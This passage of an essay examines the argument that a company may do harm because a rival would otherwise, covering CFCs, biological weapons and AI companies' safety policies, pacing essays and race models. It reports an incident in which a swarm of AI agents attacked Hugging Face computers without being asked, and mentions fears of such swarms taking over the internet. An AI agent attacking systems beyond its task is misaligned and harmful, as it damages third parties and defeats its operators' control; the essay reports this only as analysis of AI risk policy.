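DuPont then went further than the protocol required. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that three American senators asked the company to stop making CFCs in February 1988 and that its chairman refused in March. That month a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and three weeks after the refusal DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas promised a complete phase-out of the most damaging CFCs by the end of the century and urged all countries to ratify the protocol faster. If DuPont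 had cared only about what its competitors did, it would have waited for them.

### America's biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on what the Soviet Union did. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

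Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviets would carry on regardless would have been right, but this would have been a poor argument for keeping the American programme because, as with hydrogen bombs, American weapons would have added to the Soviet ones, not replaced them. Nixon's advisers also thought that germs were unreliable in battle, that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and that the United States had little to gain from showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. If they were right, neither payoff table applies, because America was better off without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

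The Biological Weapons Convention was much weaker than Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, because it did not provide for inspections. The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed against the hydrogen bomb could have been verified by detecting test explosions, but a germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, and no test has to be visible from abroad. Secrecy made the Soviets suspicious of the Americans too. Some former Soviet weapons scientists have said they assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and removed one of the reasons for it.

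### When a conditional promise is cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that cheap talk may not be enough to secure restraint in the assurance game, even though both firms want to hold back together. Suppose A secretly intends to race. It gets 3 if B holds back and 2 if B races, so it still wants B to hold back and will promise restraint to bring that about. A sincere firm would make the same promise, so B learns little from hearing it.

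B learns more from the promise if breaking it is expensive. Suppose both firms in the prisoner's dilemma deposit two units with a bank, and a firm loses its deposit if it races while the other holds back. Racing alone now pays 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint. If the other firm races, racing still pays 2 and holding back pays 1. The deposits turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and neither firm has promised to hold back alone.

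Firms that meet repeatedly can punish each other without a bank. Suppose that after each round there is a probability d that the two firms will face the same choice again, and that each promises to hold back until it discovers the other racing, and to race from then on. A firm that cheats gains one unit a round until its rival finds out, and loses one unit a round afterwards. If discovery takes n rounds, keeping the promise pays only if

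dⁿ ≥ 1/2.

In other words, there must be at least an even chance that the contest will last long enough for the punishment to begin. The minimum value of d is 0.5 if a rival discovers cheating after one round, but about 0.97 if a cheat can hide for twenty. Conditional promises therefore work best when rivals can observe each other and expect to compete for a long time, and work badly when a single secret success could end the contest.

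The wording of the promise also matters. If five companies each promise to stop once the other four have stopped, they can all keep their word without ever stopping, which is the deadlock Pitt described. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by binding its members at the same time, once enough of them had joined. A company can do the same by promising to stop on the day that named rivals sign the same promise. Some AI companies have made their safety policies partly conditional on what competitors do, and these policies could lead to the same deadlock if each company waits for the others to act first.

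The condition must also be one that others could meet. If a coal company will close its mines only when every other coal mine in the world has closed, even the smallest producer can block the closure. If the company chose that condition because it expects others not to meet it, it is in effect refusing to close its mines.

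## How AI companies have used the argument

Sam Altman used a version of the argument in May 2015, seven months before he, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email combines an inevitability claim with "better us than them". It became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

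A new laboratory adds to Google's work instead of replacing it, much as a second country's arsenal adds to the first's. It also gives later founders another rival to cite. OpenAI was founded partly because Altman had said that Google would build powerful AI. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. By then, anyone who made the same argument could name OpenAI as the rival.

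Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, made a replaceability claim when he left Google in May 2023 to speak about its dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He was talking about the past, and since he called it an excuse, he probably did not think it justified his work. The claim may not have been true for most of his career, because few researchers worked on neural networks in the decades when they were out of fashion.

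### Clauses about rivals

Companies have also written the argument into their safety policies, which matter more than emails and interviews because they describe what a company will do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company must have before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce that it was lowering its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

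This is a replaceability claim, and a more careful one than most. The first condition is a test of the replacement premise and the third is a test of the equivalence premise, although OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. The least careful developer still determines the minimum standard for everyone else.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser than OpenAI's clause. The company said that some protections do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, so its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. OpenAI's clause applied only after a rival had done something dangerous, whereas Google DeepMind could cite its rivals' failure to adopt protections as a reason not to adopt them itself. A clause like this risks the deadlock that Pitt described.

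### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had safeguards to match the model's capabilities. This promise did not depend on what other companies did, except that a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to consider lower safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

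Anthropic replaced the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released on 24 February 2026. In the introduction to version 3.4, in force from 8 July, it attributes the change to "a collective action problem" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would "set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. The first point is a replaceability claim, and the second is the "better us than them" argument. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

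In its February announcement, Anthropic gave other reasons. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but they could not show that the risks were high either, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that future models would need. The announcement cites RAND, a research institute, which reported that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

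That last reason does not support continuing, because if Anthropic could not build the safeguards, its old promise would have required it to stop until it could. Only the claim about rivals is a reason to continue without them.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' behaviour determines what it must do:

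| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay as needed until it can |
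| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments are conditional, and the first two could require a real sacrifice. But many situations fall under neither of those two. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and only one competitor is careless. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor is careful.

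The gap may also be the normal state of the industry. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else will "soon" catch up, though the policy does not define "soon".

The definition of "highly capable" is also demanding. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research. The second test requires progress to be at least twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and at least twice as fast as it has ever been over a sustained period without such help. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing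 it by as much.

In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers believed AI was much of the reason. The estimate is close to the second test but does not show whether Anthropic has met it, because it covers only one kind of task and compares Anthropic's pace with that of a year earlier, when AI may already have been helping. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

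### For and against the change

The case for the new policy starts with the premise that a promise is weak if the company making it expects to break it. Anthropic says it could have defined the safeguards for future models so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. It chose to admit the problem instead. A defender could add that voluntary policies are useful partly as drafts for legislation, and that a government can more easily require a protection that several companies already use, even if none of them has made an unbreakable promise.

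The new version also requires Anthropic to show more of its reasoning. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the risks of its models and say when it thinks they pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies on that comparison to go ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to persuade governments to act. When the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Few arms exporters or coal companies have had to publish a similar account before arguing that someone else would take their place.

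The critics' best evidence comes from the same announcement. Anthropic writes that its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. It also says that, on its own and at reasonable cost, it built the safeguards it needed in 2025. A promise that did not depend on rivals had therefore influenced them, which is the kind of side effect Glover thought people overlook. Anthropic gave up that promise because of a situation that it expected but had not yet seen, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has misbehaved.

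A narrower objection concerns the word "unavoidably" in the policy's definition of "marginal risk analysis", the comparison with other companies. The definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But the policy also commits Anthropic to trying to reduce those risks through its example and lobbying, so Anthropic evidently does not think they are entirely unavoidable.

Anthropic has kept the option of pausing on its own. In an April 2026 revision, it made clear that it might pause even where none of the three commitments applied, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and nobody outside the company could show that Anthropic had broken it.

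In June 2026 Anthropic explained why it was not calling for an immediate unilateral pause. Quartz (2026) reports its argument that one laboratory stopping would change who led the field without giving society the wider deliberation it needed. Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so. It thought verification would be hard because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. This argument combines replaceability with competition. Anthropic described the agreement it would want but did not promise to stop if others accepted it.

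### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He called this pacing and said it meant taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators confirming it, not halting progress.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

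He also explained that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so he did not see what they would have done with the extra time. He thought current models could teach them a great deal, and that even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore accepted that a delay can be worthwhile even if the technology arrives in the end.

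The essay still contains the older arguments. Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", which combines replaceability with "better us than them". He also made the competition claim, that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom", but used it to argue for common rules. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The first was the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

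Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records how quickly other leaders agreed. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

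None of the three named a model he would delay or a rival who would have to delay one too, so their statements were opinions, not conditional commitments. They still weaken the replacement premise, because a company that says its competitors will carry on regardless now has to explain why they would, when they say they would rather slow down. It could answer that an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race if others don't, and that Chinese developers had said nothing similar.

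Late the same night, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to use regulation against competitors. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented the dare as proof that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down.

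The AI companies do not need permission to slow down alone, and Sacks was right to ask for evidence of sincerity. But slowing down alone is too strict a test, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to stop by itself. His dare is also hard to reconcile with an argument he was promoting the same day, that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. If he believed that, he had reason to hope the companies would refuse.

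Karpf (2026), another critic, thought the companies should not be setting the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom and wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation decides which uses of a technology make money. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. The leading company may well gain from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current place. This is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it does not show that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

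### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

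The accord's one advantage over the companies' separate policies is that the main American rivals accepted the same terms on the same day, so nobody had to go first, as was also true of the Montreal Protocol. Unlike that treaty, the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, emphasise. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is about checking the companies' work, and they signed it seventeen days after their leaders had called for a slower pace.

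Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as a success, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. He had asked them to slow down without government involvement, but the government instead obtained a promise that did not require a slowdown.

### What Anthropic did by December

Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it infeasible is an inevitability claim. He gave three reasons for calling it undesirable, and only one depends on what others would do, namely that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The other two are that AI's benefits are great and that he believes it can be built safely.

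Amodei added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Someone who relied wholly on replaceability would carry on even then, since a rival would build the unsafe system anyway. The remark implies that Anthropic would refuse to do some things whatever its rivals did, which is closer to its 2023 policy than to its current one. But stopping depends on what the company comes to believe, and its income depends on believing that AI can be built safely.

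The essay also reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also paused model launches and given outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Amodei had promised in September. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that it was moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

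Anthropic also made two promises. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are so close together. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports METR's estimate of the company's doubled pace, which puts the delay in proportion. Suppose all improvement stopped for six weeks of the year, which is more than Anthropic announced. At double the old speed, the remaining 46 weeks would still bring

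2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77

times as much progress as the whole of the previous year. The delay could still be valuable if the company used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, but it would not return development to the pace of 2025.

Amodei also proposed a law that would apply to his competitors. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI could improve itself, and block the training or release of models whose safeguards lagged behind their capabilities. A company that blames competition should want such a law. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could help to improve its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic adopted on its own. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly indicates how much extra caution the company thinks it cannot take alone, although it also called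 the shorter period an experiment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Under this strategy, Anthropic adopts good safety practices, and its success in hiring pushes other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and so encourages others to compete on both. He thinks even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify encouraging the race to superintelligence.

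Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also accepts that the strategy would work to some extent from second place. If Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole industry, its rivals would have taken longer to reach the same point without that lead.

Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a threat to the company. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. Other news may have contributed, and one day's trading is a poor guide to a long race, but the rise offers little evidence that a six-week delay would cause a company to fail.

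## Whether the AI race makes the argument stronger

An AI company that cites competition as a defence can name its rivals and say roughly how far behind they are. This makes its argument stronger than Dow's in 1967, when no other company was making napalm. But AI also differs from the earlier cases in who would suffer from an accident and in how few companies would have to agree to prevent one.

### How soon another company would catch up

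In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. In September 2026, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, listed four top American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

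Possible replacements are therefore about as scarce as makers of advanced fighter aircraft, but they could step in much sooner. The leading American companies are usually a few months apart, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's lead over China in AI research at a few months as well. Customers can also switch models far more easily than an air force can switch fighters. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would probably match its current models within months. On speed alone, the replacement premise is much stronger for AI than for fighters.

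However, these gaps describe a race in which the leaders are still running, and the followers learn from them. A follower can distil a leader's model, which means training its own model on the other's answers, or it can steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that on a five-level scale of security, most people put AI companies at level two or three, while only the fifth would keep out a determined and well-funded state. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

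Chinese developers also depend on American chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* summarises a policy paper in which Anthropic cites an estimate that China's Huawei will supply only 4% as much computing power as the American chip maker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models to smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and systematic distillation.

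If Anthropic is right, a Chinese company that is four months behind has shown that it can copy an advance in four months. That gap doesn't measure how long the company would need to make the advance itself, just as the time Soviet physicists took to copy the Nagasaki bomb doesn't measure how long they would have needed to develop one on their own. If every leading American company slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they would have less to copy.

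This point is weaker against a single American company. Its domestic rivals do their own research on similar chips, so they would lose much less if it left the race. The replacement rate is therefore probably close to 1 for one American company's capabilities but a good deal lower for those of all American companies together. A company that says "China would do it" is usually talking about what would happen if all American companies stopped, although it controls only its own conduct.

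### Two ways to add up the risk

Capabilities are not the harm, however. Suppose three companies are developing powerful AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

If one company quits and the others carry on exactly as before, this falls to

1 − 0.95² = 9.8%.

Quitting removes about 4.5 percentage points of risk, nearly all of the quitter's 5%. The replacement rate for the harm is only about 0.1, even if the other two companies soon take over all the quitter's customers. Those companies were going to build their own systems anyway, so the quitter's would have been an additional system.

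The others might change their behaviour, for example by hiring the quitter's engineers or by taking less care because a safety-minded competitor has gone. If the risk from each of the remaining two rises from 5% to 7.4%, quitting leaves the total risk unchanged, since 1 − 0.926² is also 14.3%. A company that relies on this possibility should explain why its departure would make its rivals about 50% more dangerous.

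The assumption of independence matters more. If the 5% mostly reflects doubt about whether a training method that all three companies use can produce safe systems, the companies will succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the total risk is 5% whether there are three companies or two, and one company's quitting doesn't reduce it.

The calculation also changes if only the first company to reach some level of capability creates the danger, perhaps because its system then prevents anyone else from building another. If three companies are equally likely to be first and each would create a 5% risk, the total risk is 5% whether or not one of them quits. Quitting then helps only if it delays the eventual winner and people use the extra time well, or if the winner is safer than the quitter would have been. It can do harm if the quitter was the most careful company. For example, if the companies'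 risks are 2%, 8% and 8%, the average is 6%, but it rises to 8% if the careful company leaves.

AI companies that say "better us than them" usually have something like this second case in mind. The incidents of 2026 look more like the first. According to Parrack, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. Those agents did not need to be the first of their kind to do damage, and if OpenAI had not run them, another company's agents would not have attacked the same computers in their place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that the danger may not end with the first AGI, because its successors could go wrong or fall into the wrong hands years later, in which case every developer would keep adding risk.

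Both cases could be partly true. Each company may be adding its own risk of serious accidents now, while a much larger danger depends on who builds the first system that nobody can stop. A company can fairly cite its rivals to discount its share of the larger danger, but it is fully responsible for the accident risk it adds.

### How rivals affect one another's caution

The calculations so far treat each company's carefulness as fixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of an AI race circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures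 the enmity between the teams.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by dropping slightly below s − Δ, and its victory would then be worth about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It is content to lose as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If e is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.2, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.5.

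In this model, the effect of quitting depends on the gaps between the teams. Take three teams with capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and let e be 1. The chance of disaster is 90%. If the second team quits, the leader has a margin of 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%. If the leader quits, the second team has a margin of 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. With capabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, however, the chance of disaster starts at 60% and rises to 90% if the leader quits, because the two remaining teams are only 0.1 apart. A leader can therefore be right that quitting would make things worse, but to tell whether it would, the leader has to know how close its followers are to each other.

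A runner-up has a much weaker case for staying, because its departure can give the leader more room to be careful and never gives it less. Anyone who joins just behind the leader, as OpenAI set out to do against Google, makes the race more dangerous in this model unless they expect to be considerably safer once in front.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. They were more surprised to find that information about the teams' relative progress can too. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much caution it must give up to win, whereas a team that doesn't know its position may keep more. This is a problem for agreements that depend on openness. Outside evaluators would do best to report on a company's safeguards without telling its rivals how far ahead it is.

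The model assumes that teams calculate perfectly and that only the winner's safety matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave, using 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, earning a player 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

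The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

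Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%. The researchers had expected the maximum to matter but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' results on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices either.

The rules help to explain why the highest maximum did not frighten people more, since choosing Unsafe occasionally paid very well as long as the other player kept choosing Safe. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe once against such an opponent would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect about 7 units.

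Players did tend to respond to an opponent's Unsafe choice by choosing Unsafe themselves. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice made the odds of choosing Unsafe 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe.

The effect in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against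 interpreting them as cause and effect.

An online game for small sums also differs greatly from corporate decision-making, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, if companies respond to one another even half as strongly as the participants did, the equivalence premise is hard to defend. It treats the rival's conduct as fixed, whereas a company that cuts corners gives its rivals a reason to cut them too. Glover's spirals would then run towards caution as well as risk, since the participants were also more inclined to play Safe after their opponent had.

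### A catastrophe that would strike everyone

Dow's directors were not exposed to the napalm their company made, but the worst AI accidents would kill the developers along with everyone else. Grace argued from this in a May 2023 article for Time that AI is not an arms race. A country that gets far enough ahead in an ordinary arms race wins, but the winner of the AI race may be the AI itself, so even the fastest developer can lose by rushing. She compared the developers to people crossing thin ice towards treasure. They may all get there if they walk, but someone who sprints for fear that another will sprint first can drown everyone.

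One might expect this shared danger to make everyone careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't. In his model, two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise each player loses D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
coming second: −(1 − π)D.

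The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. Let I be 10, D be 100 and π be 0.8. If V is 25, the first player expects to lose 10 and the second to lose 20, so each hurries to deploy even though it expects a loss. This happens whenever V is between 12.5 and 37.5, a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". If D doubles, the top of the range rises to 62.5 but the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes more deployments loss-making in expectation without preventing any of them.

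The model supports the defence less than it appears to, because it assumes what the defence has to prove. It compares deploying with letting a rival deploy at the same moment and with the same risk, which assumes both the replacement premise and the equivalence premise. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than losing 10 or 20. Tan discusses another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas his describes a race in which the rival is already accelerating.

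Even then, a short delay can reverse the result. Tan assumes that the risk shrinks as safety research continues. Suppose that research halves the risk every year, and that if one player stands aside, the other deploys a year later than the first would have. The player who stands aside then has an expected loss of 10 instead of 20, the same as if it had gone first. If the delay is any longer, standing aside is better. So the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if standing aside does not delay deployment.

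Sharing the prize also helps. With the original numbers, the suicide region disappears if the runner-up receives 40% of V. Tan recommends such sharing together with legal liability for unsafe deployment.

Tan also models "better us than them". A player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, which he calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference in safety. If D is 100 and a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium is 10. That is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if its AI were worthless. Because the premium grows with D, the players most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to race. If both players believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is mistaken.

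Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction will not slow the race. The leaders of rival companies called for a slower pace after the Hugging Face attack, which fits this prediction poorly, but nobody has yet shown that the industry as a whole has slowed down.

The moral side of the difference premise changes with AI because a catastrophe that killed everybody would kill the same people whichever company caused it, whereas bombs from different makers might kill different people. MacAskill's petrochemical engineer is therefore a closer comparison than his wheat speculator. An AI company that is certain to be replaced can say, more truthfully than an arms maker could, that it leaves no one worse off.

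The size of the potential harm weakens the company's defence. Suppose its work appears to add 5 percentage points to the risk of human extinction, and the replacement rate is 0.99. The work then really adds 0.05 points, which in a world of 8 billion people is 4 million deaths in expectation. Near-complete replacement would excuse most of the harm from a shipment of tear gas, but here the remaining harm is enormous. The defence needs a replacement rate practically indistinguishable from 1, and nobody can estimate AI risk that precisely.

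The developers' own lives would also be at risk, but this does not count in their favour. A man who races his car through a village risks his own life along with the villagers', and we don't usually think better of him for it, since they did not agree to the race. At most, his willingness to risk his own life is evidence that he sincerely believes the risk is small.

### Who wants to slow down

Few industries look easier to coordinate than AI. Five American AI developers signed the White House accord on the same day, whereas an agreement to limit coal would have to bind thousands of mines. Martin thinks the companies believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. He also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, which is a form of the inevitability claim.

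Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, is less convinced that the companies are trapped. He has argued that many of the people and organisations in the race are racing because they want to, and would not slow down just because a careful competitor did. There is good evidence for this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stresses the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals.

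If Karnofsky is right, the replacement premise is stronger for a company that would rather slow down, because the companies eager to race will carry on without it. His argument doesn't excuse the eager companies, since nobody is forcing them to race. The argument also suits his employer, and the September statements count somewhat against it. The companies could test it by offering one another a reasonable, verifiable agreement to slow down, because a rival that refused would show that it wanted the race.

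Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and being left behind 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1, because it makes catastrophes and nuclear war more likely and shortens the time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, for example, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. They also lower racing alone to 3, because even a country that builds AGI first may not get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals, which could copy, steal or sabotage its systems.

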